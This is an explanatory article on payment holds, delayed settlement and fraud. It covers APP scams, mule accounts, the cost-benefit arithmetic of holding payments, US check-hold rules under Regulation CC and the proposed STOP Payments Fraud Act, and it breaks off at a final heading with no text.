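# Payment holds and delayed settlement as defenses against fraud

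## How a payment moves and where time can be added

With a payment hold, a bank stops a particular payment or deposit while someone checks it. Delayed settlement leaves a gap between the order to pay and the transfer of money that discharges the debt. Both are based on the premise that a victim or a bank often needs time to notice a fraud, and that keeping money is much easier than getting it back. Banks, card networks and securities markets all allow for this time, some by waiting before they pay and others by keeping a right to reverse the payment afterwards. However, honest customers also have to wait, and honest sellers are less sure of their money.

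In the United Kingdom, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. They stole another £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, 8% more than in the same period a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

### From instruction to finality

Suppose a customer owes a furniture shop 1,000. Whatever the method, the payment starts with an instruction, which is the order to pay. Authentication establishes that the order comes from the person it appears to come from. In clearing, the banks exchange the details and work out what each owes the other. In settlement, the customer's bank pays the shop's bank, typically by a transfer between their accounts at the central bank. Finality is the point after which nobody can undo the payment without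 the shop's consent or a legal order. CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* describes final settlement as "a legally defined moment". (CPMI is the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, through which central banks set standards for payment systems.) The law and the system's rules set that moment, regardless of what the customer's banking app shows.

Posting is the step at which the shop's bank credits the shop's account and lets it spend the money. It has no fixed place in this order and can come well before settlement, as the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Fast Retail Payment Systems* (2014) explains. At that time, banks in Britain's Faster Payments system settled with each other three times a day, and those in South Korea's system settled the next day, but recipients in both could use the money almost at once. Because a thief can withdraw money once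 it is posted, slow settlement between banks does not help a defrauded customer unless the recipient also has to wait.

A customer who pays by check signs an order to pay and hands it to the shop. The shop deposits the check, and its bank sends it, usually as an image, to the customer's bank, which only then examines the signature and the balance. Authentication therefore comes late, possibly after the shop has delivered the goods. The shop's credit is provisional until the customer's bank has paid and its deadline for returning the check has passed. A bank that lets a depositor spend 1,000 during that time has in effect lent 1,000 against a check that could still be returned.

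With a card, the shop first asks the customer's bank whether the payment is good. Mojaloop's *Glossary*, from an open-source payments software project, defines this step, authorization, as a request by the payee, through its provider, for confirmation from the payer's bank. Approval takes seconds and usually sets the 1,000 aside, but no money has moved yet. The shop later submits the sale for clearing, and the banks settle in a batch. Even then the payment isn't final, because the customer's bank can start a chargeback, a reversal under the card network's rules.

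In an instant transfer, the customer enters the shop's account details and approves the payment with a passcode or fingerprint. The customer's bank checks the order, debits the account and sends a message to the shop's bank, which credits the shop's account, usually within 10 seconds according to FinTech Futures' *The rise of instant payments*. The Federal Reserve's *Fraud and instant payments* warns that the payment is then irrevocable and that the recipient can withdraw the money immediately.

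Who can still stop the 1,000 depends on the method as much as on the stage:

| Stage | Check | Card purchase | Instant transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer, by telling the bank not to pay | The customer, by abandoning the purchase | The customer, until the moment of approval |
| Authentication | The customer's bank, once the check reaches it | The customer's bank, by declining | The customer's bank, by refusing or holding the order |
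| Clearing | The customer, or the customer's bank by returning the check unpaid | The shop, by cancelling the sale before submitting it | The shop's bank, by rejecting the message, within seconds |
| Settlement | The customer's bank, until its deadline for returns | The customer's bank, through a chargeback | Nobody; the shop may already have spent the money |
| Finality | Nobody; a legal claim may remain | Nobody, once the time for disputes is over | Nobody, without the shop's consent or a legal order |

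### Push, pull and the time that instant systems removed

Checks and cards are pull payments, in which the shop's bank requests the money from the customer's bank. A transfer is a push payment, in which the customer orders the bank to send the money. Instant systems such as Faster Payments and RTP, an American network run by The Clearing House, carry only push payments, as PYMNTS's *The Benefits And Challenges Of Real-Time Push Payments* explains. The Clearing House argues that this reduces fraud risk. Anyone who pays by pull has to hand over account details, and a thief who obtains them can reuse them.

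That argument holds for stolen details, but not when a lie persuades customers to send the money themselves. The bank also has less reason to refuse a push payment, because the order comes from its own customer and its ordinary job is to carry it out. In a pull payment, the request comes from a stranger who may have no right to the money, so the rules allow for returns.

Payments were once slow because paper had to travel and banks processed payments in batches, not because anyone designed the delays to prevent fraud. Money in traditional retail systems usually reached the recipient one or more days after it left the payer's account, according to CPMI's *Fast payments* (2016), and checks could take several days. People came to rely on this gap. A customer who spotted a wrong amount could call the bank before it processed the payment, and banks had review periods in which they could still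 reverse the funds. PaymentsJournal's *Instant irrevocable payments demand a fraud prevention reboot* discusses the loss of this safety net with instant payments. More than 70% of the jurisdictions in Central Banking's *Payments Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026) have an instant retail payment system, up from 51.4% in 2022.

British figures do not clearly show how much protection the old delays gave. In 2025, banks stopped 96% of attempted check fraud by value before any loss occurred, compared with 70% for unauthorised fraud as a whole. But the same UK Finance series shows £12.3 million of check fraud prevented and £5.6 million lost in 2023, a success rate of only 69%. The clearing timetable can hardly explain such a large change in two years, but a few large forgeries could, because the totals are so small. Faster Payments, Britain's instant payment system, carried 94% of the transfers that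 British customers were deceived into making in 2025. It is also the ordinary way to send money in Britain, so that share alone is weak evidence about the effect of speed.

### Fraud with and without the customer's consent

An unauthorised payment is one that a third party makes without the account holder's consent, for example with a stolen card number. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, account holders send the money themselves because someone has lied about who will receive it or what it is for. A caller may pose as the bank's security team and tell them to move savings to a "safe account", or a seller may advertise a car that does not exist.

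In Britain, authorised push payment (APP) fraud is less common than unauthorised fraud, but the average loss is much larger. UK Finance counted 3.81 million unauthorised cases in 2025, with losses of £703.4 million, or about £184 a case. It counted 248,070 APP cases, with losses of £576.4 million, or about £2,300 a case. Business Quarter reported that APP losses rose 22% in the first half of 2026, while unauthorised losses fell 2%.

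For anyone designing a delay, the main difference between stolen-card fraud and APP fraud is what the customer does during it. The owner of a stolen card wants the payment stopped and only needs to notice it in time, whereas the victim of APP fraud wants it to go through. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), written for Britain's payments regulator, explains that this victim passes every identity check because the fraud targets their judgement rather than the security system. The consultancy still sees a use for slowing such payments, because fraudsters rely on hurry and a pause may let the victim think again. But the length of the pause has to reflect how long the deception lasts. Romance scams in UK Finance's data involve an average of 9.7 payments per case, and victims of investment scams sometimes take years to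 realise what has happened. A wait of a few hours with no other intervention seems unlikely to help them much.

The boundary between the categories is also less clear than it appears in the statistics. A criminal may persuade a customer to read out a one-time passcode, then use it to add the customer's card to a digital wallet. The customer has been tricked, but the later purchases are still unauthorised. British banks report that newer scams increasingly blur this distinction, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026).

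An AI agent, which carries out tasks for a user, raises a similar difficulty when it pays. The user gives the agent a card credential or access to an account, perhaps with a spending limit, and a task such as finding a sofa for under 1,000. The agent chooses the seller and sends the instruction. Authentication can confirm that the credential is valid, but not that the user would have wanted this seller at this price. If a fake shop deceives the agent, the user has consented to using the agent but arguably not to the payment, so the case fits neither definition well. The user may also learn of an instant transfer only after it is final. Anyone who lets an agent spend money has to decide, as banks long have, how long a payment stays open, who may stop it and who bears the loss if nobody does.

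### Mule accounts

A fraudster who received stolen money in a personal account would be easy to find, so criminals use mule accounts to receive the money and pass it on. Some mules are people who lend their account for a fee, sometimes without understanding why anyone would want it. Criminals open other mule accounts in the names of invented people, using forged documents or faked video to pass the bank's identity checks. UK Finance recorded the disruption of 12,438 money mules in 2025.

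Suppose the 1,000 arrives in a mule account at two o'clock. Whoever controls the account sends 400 to a second bank, 350 to a third and 250 to a fourth, where other mules withdraw cash, buy cryptocurrency or send the money abroad. Each of these transfers can also be instant and final. The victim's bank sees only the original payment, and when it asks for the money back, the receiving bank may find an empty account. FinTech Futures describes criminals moving money on within seconds. The technology allows this, but it may not be typical. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) refers to a "golden hour" after the payment, when there is still a fair chance of intercepting the funds.

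The speed of communication between banks matters as much as the speed of the payment. British banks share a platform on which the victim's bank can alert the receiving bank in real time, which improves the odds of freezing the money. Across borders, differing privacy laws hinder such sharing, and banks lose track of the money mules, according to the PIE task force's *Enhancing Cross-Border Payments* (2026), written by industry members of a group that CPMI convened. The task force wants a mechanism to hold or reverse suspect transactions.

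### Four ways of adding time

Withholding a deposit adds time at the receiving end. The shop's bank accepts the check for 1,000 but does not let the shop spend the money until the bank is reasonably confident that the other bank will pay. This protects the shop's bank and any depositor whom a fraudster has asked to deposit a worthless check and send on part of the "proceeds". A bank can also hold an incoming transfer to catch a mule. The Reserve Bank of India regards a delay at the recipient's end as a second layer of defense if the controls on the payer's side fail, though it prefers a delay on the payer's side because it is easier to implement.

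A bank can place a hold on an outgoing transfer that looks suspicious. The hold keeps the 1,000 in the customer's account and gives the bank time to question the customer or contact the receiving bank. Its usefulness depends on how well the bank identifies suspicious payments. A fraud that resembles an ordinary payment goes through without a hold, and the bank also stops some legitimate payments, which are called false positives.

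A cooling-off period is a fixed wait after an event, such as adding a new payee or logging in from a new phone. It applies whether or not the bank suspects fraud, so it can catch frauds that the bank's software misses, but it also delays everyone who triggers it. Because the rule is the same for everyone, a fraudster can learn it and plan around it.

The remaining method is to release the 1,000 at once but keep a right to reverse the payment, as card networks do with chargebacks. The customer then has time to find out that no sofa is coming, but the seller can't be sure of keeping the money. This works best when the money can be recovered from someone at the other end. Banks and payment firms vet the merchants whose card payments they handle and can recover a reversed payment from them, but they have no such prospect with a mule account. The closest equivalent for transfers is a recall, in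 which the sending bank asks the receiving bank to return the money. CCPC's *Instant payments*, guidance from Ireland's consumer authority, cautions that a recall is not guaranteed to succeed.

The difference affects who bears the loss. Customers in Europe bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024 and about 38% on cards, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. Card issuers bore the rest of the card losses, which means they funded much of the customers' protection themselves instead of recovering the money from thieves. British banks returned £354.3 million to APP victims in 2025, 61% of the victims' losses, but UK Finance's total combines money recovered from the receiving account with refunds paid by the victim's own bank, which leave the criminal with the stolen money.

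## Deciding which payments are worth delaying

A bank that holds a payment pays to review it and usually makes an honest customer wait, in return for a small chance of stopping a fraud. Whether the hold is worthwhile depends on how likely the fraud is, how much money is at stake and how often a hold prevents the loss.

### The arithmetic of a hold

Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, and q the chance that a hold stops a fraudulent one. L is the loss that nobody could otherwise recover, c is the cost of the delay to a legitimate payer, and k is the cost of the check. On average, a hold saves p·q·L. It costs k every time, plus c whenever the payment is legitimate. The bank should therefore hold the payment when

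p·q·L > (1 − p)·c + k

Collecting the terms in p gives the break-even chance of fraud:

p = (c + k) / (qL + c)

Suppose, for illustration, that L is £5,000, q is 0.3, c is £5 and k is £12. The break-even probability is then 17 / 1,505, or about 1.1%, so the bank should hold a payment even if it is almost 99% sure that the payment is legitimate. Among payments at the break-even probability, it would hold about 88 legitimate ones for every fraudulent one. Since a hold stops only three frauds in ten, that is about 290 legitimate payments held for every fraud prevented.

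In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) derive a simpler version, in which a bank should act when the chance of fraud exceeds the cost of the check divided by the amount. This is the same formula with q set to 1 and c to 0. In their example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs €100 on average and checking it costs €10, so the bank should check it even though it is probably legitimate. They note that a bank could add the cost of inconveniencing the customer. Setting q to 1 is the more generous assumption, because it means every check on a fraudulent payment saves the money.

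The formula also needs an accurate probability of fraud. Höppner and colleagues point out that many fraud scores could rank payments correctly by risk and still be useless for this purpose. If a system gives each of 10,000 payments a 1% chance of fraud, about 100 of them should turn out to be fraudulent. If only 50 do, the bank is unknowingly holding payments whose chance of fraud is below its break-even point.

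The break-even moves a lot when the assumptions change. Each row below changes one of the illustrative values and keeps the others:

| Assumption | Break-even chance of fraud | Legitimate payments held per fraudulent one, at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1.1% | 88 |
| L is £1,000 instead of £5,000 | 5.6% | 17 |
| q is 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 3.4% | 29 |
| c is £100 instead of £5 | 7.0% | 13 |

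Of these values, q is probably the hardest to estimate. It falls when a fraudster has coached the victim to answer the bank's questions. L is usually a little less than the amount of the payment, because banks recover some stolen money. Receiving banks returned 16% of the value of British APP claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the payments regulator.

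The formula adds up costs that fall on different people, and a bank may care mainly about its own. If it doesn't refund victims, it pays for the check while its customer gets the benefit. Britain changed this incentive in October 2024 by requiring banks to refund most victims of APP fraud, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Frontier Economics asked payment firms what they had done about fraud since 2023. Six of the 12 firms outside an earlier voluntary refund scheme reported introducing or changing payment delays, compared with two of the 11 firms in the scheme. These numbers are rough because the consultants had to classify free-text answers, but they fit the idea that banks hold more payments when they must bear the loss.

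### Why most flagged payments are legitimate

If 100 of a million payments are fraudulent, a detector that catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments will flag 80 frauds and about 5,000 legitimate payments. The flagged payments are held while the bank finds out which ones are frauds, but only about one in 64 is. When frauds are this rare, even a small error rate among legitimate payments produces far more false positives than there are frauds to find, which is known as the base-rate problem.

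On the illustrative costs, this detector is still worth using, because about 1.6% of the payments it flags are fraudulent and the break-even is 1.1%. Holding all of them would save £120,000 (80 frauds × 0.3 × £5,000) and cost about £86,000, of which £61,000 is for checks and £25,000 for delays. But with a loss of £2,300 per fraud, roughly the average for a British APP case in 2025, the saving would fall to about £55,000, and the bank would do better to let everything through. It would do better still to hold only the flagged payments whose own chance of fraud is above the break-even, because many are well below it.

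A rate of 100 frauds per million payments may be somewhat high for Britain. The country had about 248,000 APP cases in 2025, and Frontier Economics uses an average of 1.7 payments per scam. The government's estimates for its 2024 rules on delayed payments imply roughly 6.8 billion payments a year. Together, these figures give about 60 fraudulent payments per million, though the years and definitions don't match exactly. At that rate, the same detector would catch 48 frauds and flag 5,000 legitimate payments. Fewer than 1% of the flagged payments would be fraudulent, and holding them all would cost more than it saved, even if each fraud caused a £5,000 loss.

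Reducing false positives can therefore save more than catching the remaining frauds. In the original example, catching all 100 frauds with the same number of false positives would raise the net saving from £34,000 to about £64,000. Halving the false positives while still catching only 80 frauds would raise it to about £77,000.

### Published false-positive rates

Published results are much better than one fraud in 64. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) reports a fall from 7.6 false positives per fraud to 1.4 on card data from the Spanish bank BBVA, with the detection rate fixed at 89%. However, the study is old and concerns cards, where the genuine cardholder's habits help to expose a thief. In APP fraud the genuine customer makes the payment, so there are fewer signs of fraud to detect.

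For transfers, the closest figure comes from a pilot by Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments. *Pay.UK’s Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud* (2024) reports that the pilot found an average of 40% more fraud, with five false positives per fraud. At that rate, about 17% of flagged payments are fraudulent, well above every break-even in the table. However, the source is Pay.UK's own announcement of a service it was trialling with commercial partners, and it covers only detection, so we don't know how many of the victims a hold would have saved.

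The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) reports the government's estimate that between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments a year across the whole market (0.04% to 0.24% of the total) would raise a potential fraud alert under the 2024 rules. The committee reviews the government's estimates of what new regulations will cost. The estimated range is equivalent to 400 to 2,400 alerts per million payments, compared with about 5,080 in the example above. If the estimated alerts included the same 80 frauds, there would be between 4 and 29 false positives for each fraud.

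This estimate is also uncertain. A spreadsheet error in the first version put the number of alerts at 16 million to 27 million. Correcting it explains most of the fall in the estimated annual benefit to business, from £33.1 million to £9.3 million. UK Finance, the trade body, supplied the alert figures, and the Regulatory Policy Committee wanted a clearer account of how much of the split between scams and "false flags" was based on data and how much on UK Finance's judgement.

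Banks have published very little data on the payments they delay. In response to a 2022 consultation on refunds, 25 respondents told the Payment Systems Regulator to take more account of the cost of delayed and declined payments, but none offered a way to measure it. The regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) had to assume 10, 20 or 30 false positives per fraud. Three years later, Frontier Economics still could not get comparable data on false positives, how often firms hold payments or how many legitimate payments they delay. In a plausible account that outsiders cannot check, one firm reported that it initially held more payments after the refund rules began, then resolved cases faster and flagged fewer genuine payments.

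All of these rates are below 88 false positives per fraud, the maximum under the original illustrative values. A rate of 30 would be too high in each of the other rows of the table, so a bank that expects smaller losses or less effective holds can't rely on that margin.

### What a delay costs an honest payer

The only detailed estimate of c, from the Payment Systems Regulator, is based on interest. The regulator assumed delays of two working days at 5% annual interest, three at 8% or five at 10%. Combined with its assumptions about false positives, this gave a total cost to customers of £2 million, £9.6 million or £30 million a year. The interest on a £5,000 payment would be about £2, £4.80 or £10, so the illustrative £5 is close to the middle case. The regulator thought it had substantially overestimated the typical delay, but also that some payers would suffer penalties much larger than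 the interest.

An average of £5 could mean that most people lose nothing and a few lose hundreds. Business payments are the obvious concern, because a hold can stop a firm from paying its staff or disrupt a property purchase. However, Britain's financial ombudsman told Frontier Economics that complaints about delays were relatively few. The consultants' summary lists the harm to consumers from friction in the payment journey among the costs they could not quantify. Until someone quantifies that harm, a bank could reasonably use a low c for a transfer between a customer's own accounts and a much higher one for a payroll due that afternoon.

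The law also affects who bears this cost. A British bank that delays a payment under the 2024 rules must cover any resulting interest or charges, even if it eventually sends the money. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) states that the bank does not have to cover lost opportunities, such as a gain on an investment that the customer could not make in time. Only part of c therefore appears in the bank's own accounts, and the payer bears the rest.

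A refusal can cost far more than a delay. The BBVA researchers counted the full amount of each wrongly blocked card payment as a cost, because a customer whose card fails is likely to abandon the purchase. If c were the full £5,000, the break-even in the illustration would rise from 1.1% to 77%. Counting the full amount overstates the loss, since the customer keeps the money and can buy elsewhere. Still, the comparison explains why a bank might hold a payment on evidence too weak to justify refusing it.

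### Suspicion, events and amounts

Delaying a payment because it looks suspicious lets a bank focus its checks where fraud is most likely. UK Finance has estimated that higher-risk payments are commonly less than 1–3% of the total, and expected delays to affect even fewer. Axiom Economics argues that banks should remove warnings from low-risk payments, because customers who see them on every payment get tired of them and click through by habit. Many British firms have replaced simple value thresholds with more targeted checks.

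A bank doesn't always have the data it needs to judge whether a payment is suspicious. One firm told Frontier Economics that it could not see some key risk indicators for payments that customers start through another company's app. The 2024 power requires reasonable grounds for suspicion in the individual case, and HM Treasury says a bank cannot meet this requirement by treating a whole type of payment as suspicious.

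A delay triggered by a fixed event, such as the first payment to a new payee, requires no judgement about the particular payment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such payments make up 20,000 of the million in the earlier example and include 60 of the 100 frauds. The chance of fraud among them is 0.3%, too low to justify a £12 check on each. A wait without a check could be worthwhile if it stopped 30% of the frauds and cost the average honest payer less than about £4.50. If a wait without any questions stopped only 10%, the limit would be £1.50.

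Even a small obstacle can stop customers from completing a payment. A stakeholder told Frontier Economics that the share of payments completed fell by around 10 percentage points after one payment firm began asking customers to use a card reader for their first bank payment to a merchant. Some of those customers may have paid by card instead, so the figure may overstate lost sales. Still, it suggests that people dislike obstacles more than the interest lost during a delay would imply.

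An amount threshold is the easiest trigger to explain, and Indian data support using one. The Reserve Bank of India reports that transfers above ₹10,000 account for about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the value, and it has proposed a one-hour delay for many of these transfers. The average fraud above the threshold is therefore about 80 times as large as the average one below it. A threshold of ₹50,000 would still cover nearly 92% of the value without delaying payments between the two amounts.

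A threshold also delays the legitimate payments that exceed it, which these percentages don't count. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's figures, about 0.02% of the money sent through Faster Payments in Britain goes to APP fraud. At that rate, a £5,000 payment has an expected fraud loss of £1, and a wait that stopped 30% of frauds would save 30p. The inconvenience of a short wait might be worth less than that to the average payer, but a manual check would certainly cost more. A threshold also leaves out most Indian victims, and ₹5,000 may be a serious loss for some of them. A fraudster who knows the threshold can ask for several smaller payments, but the bank can counter this by adding up payments to the same recipient.

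A bank that can estimate the chance of fraud doesn't need a separate amount threshold for its holds. The BBVA researchers multiplied each payment's estimated fraud probability by its amount and applied their cutoff to the result. The illustrative formula works similarly, with a break-even probability of about 11% for a £500 loss and 0.3% for a £20,000 loss. Holds triggered by fixed events and amounts can then catch frauds that the model misses, if the wait causes little enough disruption.

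## Holding deposited checks in the United States

United States rules limit how long a bank may hold the money from a deposited check. They use all three triggers: suspicion, events and amounts.

### Why Congress limited holds

Before 1987, most states let banks decide how long to hold a check. Some banks held checks longer than they needed to collect the money, and could earn interest on it while their customers waited. Congress responded with the Expedited Funds Availability Act, which set deadlines for making deposits available. Congress also directed the Federal Reserve to reduce these deadlines to "as short a time as possible" (quoted in a letter to the Fed's chairman, Office of Senator Fetterman, 2026).

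The Expedited Funds Availability Act bases the length of a hold on how soon a bank can reasonably expect to learn that most bad checks have gone unpaid. Congress therefore accepted that some bad checks would come back after the depositor could spend the money.

The Fed carries out the Act through Regulation CC. The FDIC's *Expedited Funds Availability Act* explains that one part of the regulation sets the deadlines and exceptions, while another covers the prompt return of unpaid checks. The two parts depend on each other because a short hold is safe only if the bank learns quickly that a check is bad.

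### The usual schedule and its exceptions

Banks must make cash deposits, wire transfers and other electronic payments available by the next business day. The same deadline applies to several kinds of check that are supposed to be safe, including Treasury checks and cashier's checks (which a bank writes on its own account) that the payee deposits in person. It also applies to the first $275 of all other checks deposited in a day.

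The rest of an ordinary check must be available by the second business day after the deposit, so a customer who deposits a check on Monday can normally spend the money on Wednesday. A bank may release the money sooner, or it may wait one more day before letting the customer withdraw most of it in cash or send it electronically.

America's Credit Unions' *An Overview of the Reasonable Cause to Doubt Collectibility Exception* lists six exceptions to this schedule, none of which lets a bank hold cash or electronic payments for longer. The triggers below come from eCFR's *§ 229.13 Exceptions*, the online version of the federal rules:

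| Exception | Trigger | What the bank may do |
|---|---|---|
| New account | The first 30 days after a new customer opens an account | Hold ordinary checks with no fixed deadline; hold the part of a day's Treasury, cashier's and similar checks above $6,725 until the ninth business day |
| Large deposit | Checks totalling more than $6,725 in one day | Extend the hold on the amount above $6,725 |
| Redeposited check | Another bank has already returned the check unpaid | Extend the hold on the check |
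| Repeated overdrafts | A negative balance on six banking days in six months, or on two days if the overdraft was $6,725 or more | Extend holds on all checks until six months after the last overdraft |
| Reasonable cause | Facts that support a well-grounded belief that the other bank won't pay | Extend the hold on the check |
| Emergency | A computer failure, a war or another bank's suspension of payments, for example | Extend holds until a reasonable time after the emergency |

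The $6,725 threshold took effect on July 1, 2025, and was still current in August 2026. Regulators adjust it for inflation every five years.

An extension normally means five more business days for an ordinary check. Funds from a Monday deposit would then become available on Wednesday of the following week. A bank can hold the check longer, but it must show that the extra time is reasonable. CSBS and NASCUS, which represent state bank and credit union supervisors, asked federal regulators for clear guidance on how to do this. Their *Request for Information on Potential Actions to Address Payments Fraud* notes that a bank takes on liability when it uses a longer hold.

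The bank must generally give the depositor written notice of the reason for the hold and the date it will end. If the bank holds a check for reasonable cause without giving notice at the time of the deposit, and the check turns out to be good, it generally can't keep overdraft fees that the hold caused.

Reasonable cause is the closest of these exceptions to a fraud hold, but it has two limits. A bank needs facts about the particular check, and cannot rely on the type of check or customer. Those facts must also concern whether the other bank will pay, rather than whether the check is genuine. A bank might suspect that a thief has changed the payee's name on a stolen check and still expect the other bank to pay it, because the account is real and holds enough money.

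The official commentary, reproduced by BankersOnline, explains that Congress wrote the new-account and reasonable-cause exceptions into the Act and let the Fed decide whether to add exceptions for large deposits, redeposited checks and overdrafts. Regulators could therefore change those last three themselves, but loosening the reasonable-cause standard would probably require a new law.

### Why available does not mean paid

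The Fed acknowledges in its commentary, also on BankersOnline, that many unpaid checks will not be returned before banks must make the money available. Customers who can spend a deposit can easily assume that the check has cleared.

Scammers exploit this misunderstanding with fake checks. In the invented example below, a scammer posing as a new employer sends a counterfeit $3,000 check to a victim who has $200 in the bank. The scammer tells the victim to keep $500 as pay and send $2,500 to an equipment supplier, whose account is really a mule account. The victim's bank follows the usual schedule and doesn't take the optional extra day.

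| Date in 2026 | What happens | Account balance | Available to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 2 | The victim deposits the check, and the bank adds $3,000 provisionally | $3,200 | $200 |
| Tuesday, March 3 | The first $275 becomes available; the other bank receives an image of the check | $3,200 | $475 |
| Wednesday, March 4, morning | The remaining $2,725 becomes available | $3,200 | $3,200 |
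| Wednesday, March 4, afternoon | The victim sends $2,500 by instant transfer | $700 | $700 |
| Wednesday, March 4, evening | The other bank finds that the account on the check does not exist, and returns the check | $700 | $700 |
| Thursday, March 5 | The return arrives, and the victim's bank takes back the $3,000 | −$2,300 | Nothing |

The victim now owes the bank $2,300. If the victim can't pay, the bank loses the money, so banks have an interest in preventing these scams even though they may not have to refund the customer.

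Holding the money one more day would have prevented this loss. A reasonable-cause hold would have lasted until Wednesday, March 11, well after the check came back. But the bank might have no facts to justify such a hold on a $3,000 check deposited in an established account, and the check is too small for the large-deposit exception. A scammer who knows the rules can choose an amount that stays below that exception's threshold.

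Other frauds take much longer to discover. In check washing, a thief steals a genuine check, often from the mail, and uses chemicals to erase the payee's name. If the thief writes in our victim's name, the other bank sees a real account and a real signature and pays the check on March 4. The company that wrote the check might not notice until it reviews its statement on April 6. Its bank can then demand the money from the victim's bank, which generally bears the loss on an altered check it accepted. The victim's bank can try to recover the money from the victim, even though the funds were available and the check had been paid.

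A hold until March 11 would have helped here only if someone had used the time to investigate. A call to the company on March 2 could have exposed the fraud immediately. But banks often struggle to make such inquiries. The Community Bankers Association of Illinois' *Request for Information and Comment on Potential Actions to Address Payments Fraud* (2025) quotes a member who told a large bank that its customer was depositing fraudulent checks. The large bank refused to discuss it because the caller wasn't its customer. The association wants a privacy exception for these conversations. It also wants the check writer's bank to have more time to return a fraudulent check than the current limit of about a day.

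### Losses and the missing data on held checks

Criminals stole more than $1.3 billion through check fraud in 2023 and 2024, or about $650 million a year, according to a press release for Rep. Young Kim's bill to allow longer holds (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026). The figure covers losses by both consumers and financial institutions but doesn't separate fake-check scams from washed checks or other kinds of fraud, so we can't tell from it how much a longer hold would have saved.

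More than 90% of the Illinois association's surveyed members reported check fraud in each of three consecutive years. This suggests the problem is widespread, but the percentage doesn't measure how many checks each bank lost money on.

There is even less information on how often held checks turn out to be good. The Illinois association says the overwhelming majority of deposited items are good and community banks place holds infrequently, but it gives no rate for either. Its members unanimously wanted the power to hold deposits while they investigate fraud, which is evidence of demand for holds but little help in estimating how many honest depositors would have to wait.

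CSBS and NASCUS cite an American Bankers Association survey on state laws that already allow longer holds for good cause. Nearly 43% of the banks that had used these laws reported that the laws were effective against the financial exploitation of older people. This is some evidence for holds, but the survey measured the banks' opinions, and more than half of them did not report that the laws were effective.

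A bank could fairly easily collect better evidence by recording, for each held check, the reason for the hold, whether the other bank paid, and the date of any return. It could then calculate how many good checks it held for each bad one, and how many bad checks came back after the usual deadline but before the hold ended. The extra waiting time could have stopped fraud on its own only in this last group.

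### The banks' case for longer holds

In June 2025, three federal bank regulators, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, invited public comments on shortening or lengthening check holds in their *Request for Information on Potential Actions to Address Payments Fraud*. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, reproduces questions on whether faster check processing justified shorter deadlines and whether the reasonable-cause exception worked.

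Banks' trade groups asked for more time to hold checks. The Missouri Bankers Association's *Potential Actions to Address Payments Fraud* (2025) proposed letting banks hold a check for nine days if it showed signs of fraud, didn't fit the customer's history, or was deposited in an account less than a year old, even without suspicion. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, wanted wider powers to hold checks and a new power to hold suspicious electronic payments.

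Kim introduced H.R. 9331, the STOP Payments Fraud Act, on June 18, 2026. Its original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Strengthening Transaction Oversight and Preventing Payments Fraud Act of 2026* (2026), would remove the usual deadline when a bank has "reasonable suspicion" that a check "is false, unauthorized, or otherwise involves fraud". The bank would need indicators that would make a reasonable person suspect fraud, which is a lower standard than a well-grounded belief. This would cover a washed check even if the bank expects the other bank to pay it.

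The bill would create a similar exception for incoming wire transfers. For authorised push payment fraud, this exception could matter more than the changes to check holds, because a bank that suspects a customer of being a mule could stop that customer from immediately spending a victim's money. The bank couldn't base such a hold on a whole class of transfers or people, and would have to give the customer its reasons. The bill would also make clear that the Act doesn't stop the banks involved in a deposit from telling each other about a hold.

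### Whether the bill caps holds at 60 days

Published descriptions of the bill give very different limits, partly because the House Financial Services Committee amended it. *Proposed House Bill Aims to Expand Holds for Suspected Fraudulent Checks* (Gorshein, Nionakis and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's analysis, describes holds on suspicious payments as "uncapped". This is correct for the original text, which left the length to regulators, but the committee had already passed an amended version when the firm published the analysis. Two legislation trackers, PolicyRisk (in *STOP Payments Fraud Act of 2026*) and Legilist, give limits of 10 and 45 days for the amended version.

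| Provision | Original bill | Amended bill, according to the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious checks and incoming wires | No limit in the bill; regulators would set the rules | An initial hold of up to 10 days and an extended hold of up to 45 days |
| Accounts at greater risk of fraud | New-account rules for up to 60 days each time a risk event occurs | Special safeguards for up to 60 days each time |
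| Treasury and cashier's checks | No longer next-day items | Regulators decide whether to treat them like ordinary checks, for up to a year |

The 60-day limit in the original text restricts how long a bank could treat an existing account like a new one after an event that regulators associate with fraud. It doesn't apply to holds on suspicious payments, and it doesn't limit the hold itself, since Regulation CC sets no fixed deadline for ordinary checks in new accounts. PolicyRisk describes the 60 days as a maximum hold, which probably explains some of the confusion.

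Neither summary specifies whether the 45 days include the first 10. If the 45 days run from the day of deposit, a hold on the washed check deposited on March 2 could last until April 16, after the company notices the fraud on April 6. But an honest depositor whose check looked equally suspicious could also wait more than six weeks.

The committee advanced the bill 51 to 0, according to ICBA (2026), a community bankers' group that supports it. The U.S. House of Representatives lists the amended bill as formally reported by the committee on September 1, 2026, making it eligible for a full House vote. It still needs approval from both chambers and the president's signature. If it isn't law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

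### The case for shorter holds

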